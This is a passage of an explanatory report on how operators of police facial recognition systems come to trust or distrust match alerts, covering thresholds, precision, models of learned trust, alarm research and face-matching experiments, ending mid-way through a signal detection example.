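# How operators of biometric match systems come to trust alerts, and how they lose that trust

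## Match alerts and the people who check them

A biometric match system compares a measurement of someone's body, most often an image of the face, with measurements on file, and reports any that are similar enough that they may come from the same person. Police forces use these systems to find wanted people in crowds and to identify people on CCTV. Border agencies use them to check travellers against their passports. In police use, the report goes to a human operator, who looks at the images and decides whether the match is credible. That decision determines whether an officer approaches someone in the street, or a detective starts to treat someone as a suspect.

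According to the UK Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a trained officer always checks what the system has found, which makes the arrest of the wrong person far less likely. How well this check works may depend on what operators have come to expect. An operator who has seen fifty correct alerts in a row may look at the next one differently from a colleague who has just sent an officer after the wrong man. The question is how an operator's willingness to act changes after a run of correct alerts, after a visible error, and when errors are rare or never come to light.

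### From a face to an alert

Software first locates each face in a camera frame. An algorithm then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that represents its features. Each maker's algorithm has its own kind of template. The College of Policing notes in *Terminology* (2022), its reference list of terms for police in England and Wales, that a force changing its algorithm therefore has to make new templates from the original photographs.

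Comparing two templates yields a similarity score. Photographs of the same person usually score higher than photographs of different people, but the ranges overlap because a poor photograph can lower the score of a true match and a chance likeness can raise the score of a false one. The police therefore set a threshold. In live use, the system compares each passing face with every face on a watchlist, keeps the best match, and issues an alert if its score exceeds the threshold. An alert is only a possible match, not an identification. The score is not a probability, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person, and the scales differ between products.

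A stricter threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people who are on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), using street video from London and Cardiff in which 401 volunteers had walked past police cameras. Raising the threshold from 45 to 63 on this product's scale cut the rate at which the software recognised volunteers on the watchlist from 94% to 83%. It also cut the expected rate of false alerts, for a watchlist of 18,000 faces, from 1 in 830 passers-by to fewer than 1 in 20,000. A watchlist ten times as long raises the false alert rate about tenfold, because each added face is another chance of an accidental likeness. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) found in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*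 that the false matches that remain at a stricter threshold are the ones people find hardest to spot.

Under the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), the operator sees the face from the camera, the photograph from the watchlist and some information on why the police are interested in the person. The operator has to judge whether the faces match, allowing for anything that could distort the comparison, such as glare, a head covering or a crowded scene. The decision is logged. An alert alone does not justify an arrest, a search or a detention.

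### Live, retrospective and one-to-one use

Live face recognition scans passers-by and splits the human check between at least two people. One watches the screen, often in a van, and British police documents reserve the word "operator" for that role. The other is an engagement officer on the street, who makes the final decision on whether to approach. They have little time, since the person is walking away. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Star, 2026) described a typical sequence in Victoria, central London, in which an officer in the control van received an alert and local officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. Someone the police let go may therefore have been correctly matched, and an operator who sees only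 the end of the encounter could wrongly conclude that the match was false.

The chain of reviewers can be longer. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), a police officer at a British port reviews the alert first and an immigration officer reviews it next. If both see a match, a second immigration officer approaches the passenger. Each later reviewer knows that at least one colleague has already judged it a match.

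Both the Home Office and British Transport Police require the officer on the street to tell the operator how an encounter ended. This lets operators learn from the alerts they accept, but not from those they reject. The College of Policing calls a match that the operator dismisses on screen a "false alert", and uses "confirmed false alert" only once an officer has met the person and established that it is someone else. In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, a study of police trials in London and South Wales, Fussey, Davies and Innes (2020) observed that nobody checks the identity of people whose alerts the operator has dismissed, so an operator who dismisses a correct alert will probably never learn of the mistake.

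Retrospective face recognition searches a database for an unknown person in an existing image, such as a frame from a doorbell camera. An analyst checks the results at a desk, with more time than in a live search because the person isn't walking away. UK police run more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to a Home Office factsheet also titled *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). A trained operator looks through the results and passes any match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again alongside the other evidence.

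The analyst usually sees a list of candidates ranked by similarity, while the van operator sees a single pair. One setting limits how many candidates the list can hold, and another determines whether they must meet a minimum score, or threshold. In a set of slides, Grother, a specialist in testing face recognition, gives the example of a search that returns eight faces. Without a threshold, the analyst reviews all eight. With a threshold of 3.0, the analyst sees only the top face, which scored 3.142, because the runner-up scored 2.998.

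Without a threshold, every search returns wrong faces. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the software behind the Police National Database, assumed lists of up to 200 candidates, though lists in practice may be shorter. With photographs of generally good quality, the right face came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But if the person is not in the database, the analyst still receives a full list of wrong faces. The analyst cannot always tell from the scores whether the person is in the database. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, reported that for at least 5% of images, the right face often came first but with a score too low to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to judge.

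A one-to-one check tests only whether a person is the one in the document. Passport gates work this way, comparing the traveller's face with the photograph in the passport. Because the system makes only one comparison, an accidental likeness is far less likely, and a lower threshold gives the same protection. Van operators see false matches, but border officers at the gates mostly see failures to match, because they mainly deal with travellers whom the gate has turned away, most of whom are genuine holders of their passports. Someone whom the gate wrongly accepts may walk through without a second look.

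Some police officers also use a phone app to photograph a person in front of them and check the photo against a list of known people. The search is one-to-many, as in retrospective use, but the officer can ask the person questions right away.

### Why a tiny false alert rate can mean many wrong alerts

Police and manufacturers usually report accuracy as the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert. Operators instead experience precision, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. A system can have a low false alert rate and still have low precision, because almost no one who passes a camera is on the watchlist.

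Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on the watchlist, and finds 90% of those 20. It issues 18 correct alerts and misses two people. Any alert for the other 99,980 people is false, so the number of false alerts is 99,980 multiplied by the false alert rate. Precision is the share of all alerts that are correct.

| False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
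|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 faces | 18 | about 100 | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 faces | 18 | about 10 | 64% |
| 1 in 100,000 faces | 18 | about 1 | 95% |

Although the false alert rates are only 0.1% to 0.001%, the highest would send the operator here more than five false alerts for every correct one. College of Policing guidance, as the National Physical Laboratory cites it, suggests only that the rate should stay below that highest figure, 1 in 1,000, in most operations. The operator would get as many correct alerts as false ones at a rate of about 1 in 5,600, which is close to the 1 in 5,700 that the laboratory expects from the Corsight software at a threshold of 55 and a watchlist of 18,000. With a watchlist of 1,800, it expects 1 in 57,000. These estimates rest on seven false alerts from only three of the volunteers, so the true rates could differ a good deal. The clustering also means that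 a person who resembles someone on the list may set off alerts repeatedly.

The operator's job changes with each false alert rate in the table. Police deployments on Oxford Street in 2022 scanned an estimated 24,000 to 38,000 people a day, so 100,000 faces amount to roughly three busy days. At the highest rate, the operator handles about 39 alerts a day, of which about 33 are false. At the middle rate, there are about nine a day, and about a third are false. At the lowest, there are about six a day, and only one of the 19 alerts over the three days is false. The share of false alerts is even lower in Metropolitan Police figures for 2024–25, which POST, the UK Parliament's science office, puts at 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077.

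Precision can also change while the algorithm and threshold stay the same. If only two people on the watchlist walk past instead of 20, the middle rate of 1 in 10,000 still produces about ten false alerts but fewer than two correct ones, and precision drops from 64% to 15%. An operator could therefore conclude that the system is poor on a street where few people on the watchlist pass, and excellent on a street where many do. Neither impression accounts for the people the system misses, such as the two in the original example. To measure misses, police have to place known people, such as their own staff, on a special watchlist and send them through the crowd.

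### Trust, action and the terms for both

Researchers who study automation distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, as when an operator sends an officer after a match. Reliance means doing nothing when there is no alert. An officer beside the van who stops looking at faces because he assumes the cameras will catch anyone who matters is relying on the system. A person can do much of one and little of the other. Frequent false alerts give an operator reason to doubt later alerts. If someone discovers that the system missed a suspect, the operator also has reason to doubt that no alert means no suspect is there.

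Deference is accepting the system's suggestion without an independent judgement to support it. When the alert is correct, deference does no visible harm, and the log looks the same as if the operator had compared the faces carefully. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it, such as a scar that appears in only one photograph. Disuse is the opposite error, rejecting correct output from a reliable system. In their review of earlier research, Edakoth and colleagues note that human reviewers can make matters worse both by overriding accurate decisions and by failing to catch errors.

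Accepting a false alert does not by itself prove automation bias, because comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. Edakoth and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained volunteers without telling them what any algorithm had concluded, and the volunteers still mistook two different people for the same person in roughly 9% to 21% of cases, depending on the difficulty of the pairs. To show that an operator deferred to an alert, a researcher needs to know what the same operator, or a similar one, would have decided without it.

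Calibration is how closely an operator's trust in a system matches how often the system is right. At a precision of 15%, a well-calibrated operator expects most alerts to be wrong. At 95%, the same expectation would be disuse, which means relying too little on a reliable system. Even a well-calibrated operator has to look at the faces to find the one alert in twenty that is false at that precision.

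Studies of trust tend to measure either an attitude, by asking people how much they trust a system, or a readiness to act, by recording what people do with its output. In the London trials, Fussey and colleagues heard an officer at a briefing call the technology "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system", yet operators judged only 26 of 42 alerts credible enough to intercept someone. The officer may not have been one of the operators in the van, but the gap is a reason not to infer behaviour from stated belief.

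Whether an officer approaches someone is not a reliable sign of whether the operator trusted the alert. British Transport Police generally expect officers to engage once their review and a risk assessment support it, so an approach may reflect an instruction as much as confidence. An operator who doubts a match may still send an officer because a short conversation seems a minor inconvenience, while one who trusts it may let it go because every officer is busy. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) mentions that police did not stop four of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged in a year.

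An operator's prior beliefs, perhaps from a briefing like the one in London, are also distinct from learned trust, which forms through using the system. To tell the two apart, researchers need to observe the same operators before and after they gain experience, and few studies do this. Fussey and colleagues spent 35 hours at seven deployments in South Wales and more than 50 hours at six in London. That was enough to notice an operator growing sceptical over a day, but not to trace how anyone's judgement settled over months of work. Much of what researchers can say about these longer changes therefore comes from comparing different people, or from short experiments that compress experience into an hour or so.

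## Theory and alarm research: how trust in an automated aid is learned and lost

Most research on trust in automated aids comes from factories, cockpits and simulated control rooms, where psychologists studied why some people leave a reliable machine switched off while others follow a faulty one. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, called over-reliance on a machine misuse and under-reliance disuse. They concluded that trust, workload and risk all influence whether people use a machine, but that prediction is difficult because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

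Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a paper also titled *Trust in automation*, reviewed 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three types. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with the task, the workload and the risk. Learned trust concerns the particular system. It depends on what people know before they first use the system, such as its reputation, and on what they learn by using it, which is the only one of these influences that a run of correct alerts can change.

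The importance of the starting belief is less clear. A 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray suggested that operators first trust a machine on faith and only later base their trust on how it behaves. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with students and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

### Trust weighed against self-confidence

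John Lee and Neville Moray developed an early and influential account of how trust is learned, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes Lee and Moray's first study, from 1992. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after every trial. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell steeply after trials 26 and 40, when a pump failed to respond accurately.

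Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reported four experiments with the plant. A fault affected trust for several trials, not only the one in which it occurred. People tended to leave a controller on automatic when they trusted it more than they trusted their own manual control, and to take over when they had more confidence in themselves. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's own bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the automatic controllers. Because the model included each person's bias, it would probably be less accurate for an operator it had no data on.

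People can misjudge their own ability as well as the machine's. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an aid that exactly reproduced their own performance. They also cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. By the same reasoning, an operator who is confident at comparing faces may give up on a match system sooner than a less confident colleague, even if the two are equally good at it.

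Lee and See add two ideas to calibration. Resolution is how far trust changes when the machine's capability changes. An operator who trusts a system about equally at 64% and 95% precision has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust is tied to a particular component or moment. In the plant, where participants could see which pump had failed, a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A van operator who gets a false alert often cannot tell whether the cause was the light, the watchlist photograph or a chance likeness, so the doubt may spread to every later alert.

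### When an alert is worth acting on

Decision theory offers a benchmark for what an operator should do with a given level of trust. Let p be the chance that an alert is correct, B the benefit of a correct stop and C the cost of a wrong one, both compared with letting the person walk on. On average, acting is worth pB − (1 − p)C, and doing nothing is worth zero. Acting is therefore better when:

p > C / (B + C)

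If a wrong stop does as much harm as a correct stop does good, the operator should act on any alert that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong stop does three times as much harm as a correct stop does good, the probability that the alert is right has to exceed 75%. If it does a tenth as much, a probability of about 9% is enough. Two operators who trust a system equally can therefore behave differently if one thinks of a stop as a short chat and the other as an armed arrest. An operator who considers only the consequences for the police will act on weaker alerts than one who also considers the harm to the person stopped.

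The relevant p is the chance after the operator has looked at the faces, and it depends on the system's precision and the operator's skill. Suppose an operator sees a match in 90% of correct alerts and, mistakenly, in 15% of false ones. The 15% figure is an assumption within the range that Edakoth and colleagues found for untrained volunteers. These figures give the following results for the three levels of precision in the earlier example.

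| Precision of the alerts | Chance the alert is correct if the faces look the same to the operator | Chance it is correct if they look different |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 52% | 2% |
| 64% | 92% | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 68% |

At 95% precision, an alert that looks wrong to this operator still has a 68% chance of being right. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the operator does best by approving every alert, and the human check then catches nothing. The check becomes useful if a wrong stop does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, because the operator should then approve only alerts with at least a 75% chance of being right. Deferring to a very good system can thus be reasonable, unless the police treat a wrong stop as much worse than a missed one. The calculation assumes that the operator's mistakes are independent of the software's. If both tend to mistake the same lookalikes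 for a match, a face that looks right to the operator is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

### A model of learned trust

The rule says what to do with a given level of trust, but not how experience produces it. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model based on the Beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the curve. They work like tallies of good and bad experience, and the predicted level of trust is the average of the curve:

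trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. The starting values stand for what the person believed beforehand. If successes and failures had equal weight, trust would approach the share of successes. Guo and Yang estimated both weights for each person and found that failures usually weighed more.

A hypothetical operator starts with a = 4 and b = 1, as though she had already seen four correct alerts and one false one. Each correct alert adds 1 to a, and each false alert adds 3 to b.

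| What the operator has seen | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Ten correct alerts | 14 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Ten correct alerts, then one false | 14 | 4 | 0.78 |
| One false alert | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| One false alert, then ten correct | 14 | 4 | 0.78 |

One false alert more than cancels the gain from ten correct ones. Raising trust from 0.78 back to 0.93 would take another 42 correct alerts in a row, because each correct alert raises trust less as experience builds up. That would take a week of deployments at the lowest false alert rate in the Oxford Street example, with about six alerts a day. The same false alert at the start cuts trust by 0.30 instead of 0.15.

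With these weights, trust also settles below the system's precision. It approaches about 0.86 if 95% of alerts are correct and about 0.38 if 64% are correct. If trust is treated as the chance p, the rule for acting implies that this operator would reject too many alerts even after very long experience. But the model predicts how people rate their trust on a scale, and a person can give a rating of 0.38 without believing that 62% of alerts are wrong.

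Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people in a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while checking the drones' images for threats, using a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Given ten initial ratings and another after every tenth trial, the model predicted trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model. The comparison somewhat favoured the new model because the researchers removed the other models' information about participants' actions.

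Guo and Yang described most participants as rational in the model's sense, but some participants' trust swung up and down throughout, and four people reported almost no trust from beginning to end. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also found three types of trust over time. An average curve for a team of operators could therefore hide one who would not trust the system however many correct alerts it gave.

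An experiment by Yang and colleagues directly supports the unequal weights of correct and wrong recommendations. They showed 75 adults a series of pictures and then tested their memory in 40 trials. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and then rated their trust from 0 to 100. Correct recommendations raised trust by an average of 1.2 to 1.9 points, depending on the participant's own answers. Wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0 points, so it took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for one wrong one.

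Within those ranges, trust fell by 5.0 points when a wrong recommendation led a participant to abandon a correct answer, but by 3.7 when the participant ignored it and got the answer right. Trust rose by 1.9 points when a correct recommendation fixed a participant's mistake, and by only 1.2 when it confirmed what the participant already thought. A false alert that an operator dismisses on the screen may therefore harm trust less than one that sends an officer after the wrong man, although the software made the same error. A correct alert probably builds most trust when the operator would not have recognised the person without it.

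### What an operator who stops acting cannot learn

Participants in the experiments were given the correct answer after every trial, but operators of live face recognition find out what happened only for the alerts they accept. More generally, Lee and See write that people seldom use a machine they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and their trust has little chance to grow. In the pasteurisation plant, trust did not fully recover when the automation improved, perhaps partly because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer watch the automatic controller at work.

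The Beta model can illustrate the consequences for van operators, with invented people and numbers.

Ada and Ben both start with a = 4 and b = 1 and use their trust as the chance that an alert is correct. A wrong stop does one and a half times as much harm as a correct stop does good, so they act only if trust exceeds 0.60. Each gets eleven alerts, of which ten are correct and one is false. Ada's false alert comes last, so she acts on all eleven. Her trust rises to 0.93 and then drops to 0.78, which is still high enough for her to continue. Ben's false alert comes first. His trust drops to 0.50, he stops acting, and ten wanted people walk past. Nobody checks who they were, so his trust stays at 0.50. If someone had told him that the alerts he rejected were correct, his trust would have passed 0.60 after the third and ended at 0.78, the same as Ada's.

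In this model, the order of the alerts makes no difference to where trust ends up if feedback is full, but with selective feedback it determines whether Ben ever uses the system again. Even if 95% of alerts are correct, about one operator in seven will get a false alert among the first three, which with these numbers is enough to make them stop using the system. Ben's record would support his decision, since it contains one stop and one mistake.

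Selective feedback corrects too much trust more readily than too little, because operators discover false alerts when someone acts on them on the street but do not learn which alerts they wrongly rejected. In retrospective searches, even excessive trust may go uncorrected, because an analyst who forwards the wrong candidate learns of the error only if the investigation exposes it and someone reports back. Operators also do not see the people the system fails to flag, so ordinary use does not correct them if they rely too heavily on the absence of an alert.

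Few real operators would stop acting on alerts as completely as Ben. They look at the faces, and a clear resemblance may persuade them to act despite low trust. Orders, a supervisor or a colleague's successes could also lead them to act on alerts again. But an operator who acts only on the clearest alerts learns only about those, and may go on rejecting blurred but correct ones. Lee and See note that people in the laboratory sometimes let performance suffer on purpose to find out how a machine behaves. A police operator who did the same would be stopping a member of the public to test the software. Sending known volunteers past the camera, as police do to measure misses, would provide the missing evidence without such stops.

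### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Ben stopped after one error. Research on alarms more often deals with the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many alarms respond late or not at all because most of them were false. Lee and See report that people tend to respond to warnings more slowly when false alarms occur. In one experiment by Bliss and colleagues, rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this delay. Colleagues' claims about a system, even untrue ones, can therefore make up for bad experience with it.

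False alarms and misses affect operators differently. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007), 32 students performed a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. Both kinds of error made participants less willing to assume that all was well when the aid was silent, but false alarms also made them comply less with its alarms. False alarms harmed overall performance more than misses did. A match system with many false alerts could similarly leave an operator slow to act on alerts and busy scanning the crowd for faces the system might have missed.

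Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, analysed field data on 495 automatic warnings to air traffic controllers that two aircraft were on course to come too close. About 45% of the warnings were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that these controllers ignored true warnings or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning came.

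The controllers could see the traffic for themselves, which helped them tell false warnings from true ones. Ignoring a false warning is therefore a sign of skill, but anyone who simply counted unanswered warnings would mistake it for the cry-wolf effect. Van operators have a harder time checking alerts because they have the two images but no independent knowledge of who the person is, and the false alerts that reach them involve people who resemble someone on the watchlist. Whether frequent false alerts make operators careless or merely selective will depend on how well they can tell correct alerts from false ones by looking.

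Researchers have tried to find the reliability below which trust collapses. Lee and See collected estimates ranging from 60% to 90% and concluded that the level depends heavily on the system and the setting. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies, which estimated that an aid starts to do more harm than good below about 70% reliability. These figures do not transfer directly to face recognition, where a system can classify over 99% of faces correctly and still produce mostly false alerts, as in the earlier example.

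### Long runs of correct advice

A reliable system creates the opposite danger, complacency, in which the person stops checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias occurs in teams as well as individuals and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

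Their explanation centres on attention, which a run of correct alerts can affect without changing an operator's decisions. In the invented example, ten correct alerts raise trust from 0.80 to 0.93. An operator with a break-even point of 0.60 would act at either level, but she has less reason to look carefully at 0.93. A log of accepted alerts would show no change until a false one arrived.

Several experiments in Lee and See's review fit this account. People who had to watch a highly reliable automated system while doing other tasks often missed its failures, whereas people with nothing else to do detected almost all of them. Researchers found the same effect with experienced pilots and when faults were infrequent. In another study, participants were much better at noticing an automated engine display's failures after they had taken back manual control for ten minutes. Lee found in his thesis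 that operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it. Moderate doubt may therefore help an operator with other tasks.

People's stated attitudes are a poor guide to who will become complacent. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. They also suggest that infrequent checking may sometimes be the best use of limited attention. If failures are rare and checks take time, even a sensible operator will miss some.

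The first failure after a long run of success is particularly important because people have not yet learned that the system can fail. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two kinds of first failure. An aid can give wrong advice, which invites automation bias, or give no advice when it should, which exposes complacency. In face recognition, these correspond to a false alert and a missed person. Each participant can have only one first failure, and those who notice it are on guard afterwards. Experiments that average over many errors may therefore underestimate how often an unsuspecting operator would accept the first one.

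### Errors that look easy, and errors by algorithms

How much an error damages trust also depends on the kind of error. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) studied aids that failed on tasks people found easy. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, draw on that work to argue that an error obvious to a human may lead people to doubt a system's other decisions as well. That doubt is reasonable if the machine works as a person does, since someone who fails an easy case will probably fail harder ones. But face recognition software may confuse two people whom a bystander could easily tell apart and still match difficult photographs better than the operator.

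A fault's unpredictability also seems to affect trust more than its size. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, because operators could learn to work around a constant error. An operator who knows that a camera produces false alerts when the sun is low can allow for them, but not for false alerts that have no visible cause.

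Stricter thresholds may change what operators learn from errors. If false alerts become rarer but harder to spot, operators would see fewer absurd matches and lose less trust over them, but they would also be more likely to accept each false alert that remains.

Some experiments suggest that people forgive an algorithm less readily than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to base their pay on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This held even for participants who saw the model outperform the human. Watching the human make errors did not have the same effect.

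In terms of the rule for acting, this aversion means that seeing the system work can move an operator's estimate of p away from the truth, even if the system's overall record is good. But people in those experiments chose between two forecasters. An operator who rejects an alert has no competing human identification to use instead, and the alternative is often to let the person go. The aversion might be weaker in that situation, or it might be stronger because doing nothing takes no effort and nobody is likely to discover the mistake.

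### Trust over repeated trials

Recent studies track trust from one decision to the next and find different patterns. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI recommendation. Each participant judged 21 cases from one of two series, with ten correct recommendations and eleven deliberately wrong ones. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust from 1 to 7, and then learned whether the recommendation was correct.

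Both series began with four correct recommendations followed by two wrong ones. In series A, trust started at 5.04, reached 5.38 at the fourth case and ended at 3.21. In series B, it started at 4.80 and ended at 4.32. After adjustment for other factors, trust fell by 0.056 points per case in series A and did not measurably change in series B. The same number of errors therefore need not produce the same loss of trust. The two series differed in their cases and in the later order of errors, and only series B had a 45-second limit per case, so the experiment cannot show which difference kept trust from falling.

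Trust can also drop for reasons other than experience. In the fifth case, the first with a wrong recommendation, average trust fell to about 3.5 in both series, but participants gave that rating before they learned that the recommendation was wrong. The advice must have looked less plausible to many of them, yet 28 of the 68 accepted it. Over the whole session, participants accepted half of all wrong recommendations, so feedback on earlier errors did not reduce acceptance below its level at the first one, although the later cases may have been harder.

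Participants gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one, so they should have accepted a recommendation only if it was more likely right than wrong. Just under 48% of the recommendations were correct, yet participants accepted about 66% of them. About 60% of the ones they accepted were correct, so they could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, but they accepted more than the record justified. Trust ratings alone would not have revealed this excess, since the average rating was clearly lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones.

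Choudhury and colleagues compared their results with those of other repeated-trial studies. Kahr and colleagues found that trust increased when people repeatedly received accurate AI advice. Rittenberg and colleagues found that trust sometimes fell even as an aid improved, and that it was hard to rebuild after a poor start. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, though they followed correct advice more than wrong advice. They were judging images in their own field, which may have given them the self-confidence to resist the advice.

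The effect of a poor start is a problem for the simple Beta model, in which early and late errors have the same final effect if the person sees every outcome. Lee and See also cite evidence that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. Selective feedback could explain some of this pattern in real work, but not in experiments that reveal every answer. A fuller model would have to let first impressions change how people interpret later evidence. Guo and Yang's version also assumes constant reliability, but the precision an operator experiences can change whenever the police change the watchlist or move the van.

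### Carrying the findings over to faces

Most of these experiments compress many errors into a short time. Yang and colleagues' participants saw four to twelve wrong recommendations in 40 trials, usually in under 15 minutes. An operator of a precise match system might go weeks between false alerts, and the memory of one may fade before the next, which the Beta model does not account for. The operator may also have developed a habit of approving alerts quickly, which an hour in a laboratory cannot produce. Errors have changed trust more than successes consistently enough across tasks to expect the same with faces, but the size of the difference and the speed of recovery could be quite different.

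The operator's own fallible judgement is another obstacle. A participant in the pasteurisation plant could see that a pump had failed, whereas people often misjudge unfamiliar faces. An operator can therefore count a correct alert as false, or a false one as correct, and adjust his trust because of his own mistake. If he dismisses a correct alert because the faces look different to him, he may remember it as a software error. In the Beta model, that would increase b just as a real false alert would, and no encounter on the street would follow to correct his mistake.

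Stakes and responsibility also differ. Laboratory participants usually lose only a few points or a small bonus of their own. When police act on a false alert, the person wrongly identified suffers most of the harm, while the force may later be blamed for missing a suspect. Officers also work under orders and alongside colleagues who have seen the same alert. These pressures could lead operators to keep acting on a system they no longer trust, or to hesitate over alerts from one they do trust.

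## Controlled experiments: how far people follow a face-matching system

Most people recognise familiar faces easily but make many mistakes when they compare strangers. In the usual test, participants decide whether two photographs show the same person, so guessing would be wrong half the time. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, put typical error rates at 10% to 20% for good photographs taken in favourable conditions, and above 30% for photographs that vary as much as they do in real use. They also cite a study in which passport officers scored the same on average as untrained people, although individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct.

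Because people make so many mistakes unaided, experiments on deference compare what they decide with and without a machine's answer.

### Blurred faces

Police often search with a frame from a security camera, in which the face may cover only a few pixels. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested how well people match faces in such images. They showed 320 pairs of faces to 100 untrained students and university employees. One photograph in each pair was sharp, and the researchers had reduced the resolution of the other until the pupils were only 5 to 30 pixels apart. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". The researchers also ran the face recognition algorithm ArcFace on the same pairs.

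| Pixels between the pupils | Human accuracy | Human certainty | ArcFace accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty score counts a firm yes or no as 100%, a "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. At 10 pixels, participants did no better than chance but were almost as certain as at 30, while the algorithm was still right 95% of the time. Human accuracy fell below chance at 5 pixels, probably because "unsure" answers count as wrong. The pairs were difficult because the researchers had picked photographs of different people with high similarity scores and photographs of the same person with low ones.

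An analyst looking at a very blurred face may be confident in an opinion that is close to worthless. The analyst's agreement or disagreement with the system would then add little independent evidence about whether the match is correct.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Most of the experiments below use signal detection theory, which assumes that each pair of faces gives a person some impression of similarity. The person calls the pair a match if the impression is strong enough. Someone may accept more false matches because the impressions have become less informative, or because a weaker impression now seems good enough.

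Let H be the share of same-person pairs that someone accepts as matches, and F the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly accept. The function z turns each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d′, and response bias, written c, are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

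c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity (d′) measures how well someone distinguishes matches from non-matches, and a d′ of zero means they are guessing. Response bias is positive for a person who tends to answer "different people" and negative for one who tends to answer "same person".

Suppose an operator accepts 84% of correct matches and 16% of false ones. The table gives two ways in which her performance could change.

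| Operator | Correct matches accepted | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| More willing to accept a match | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
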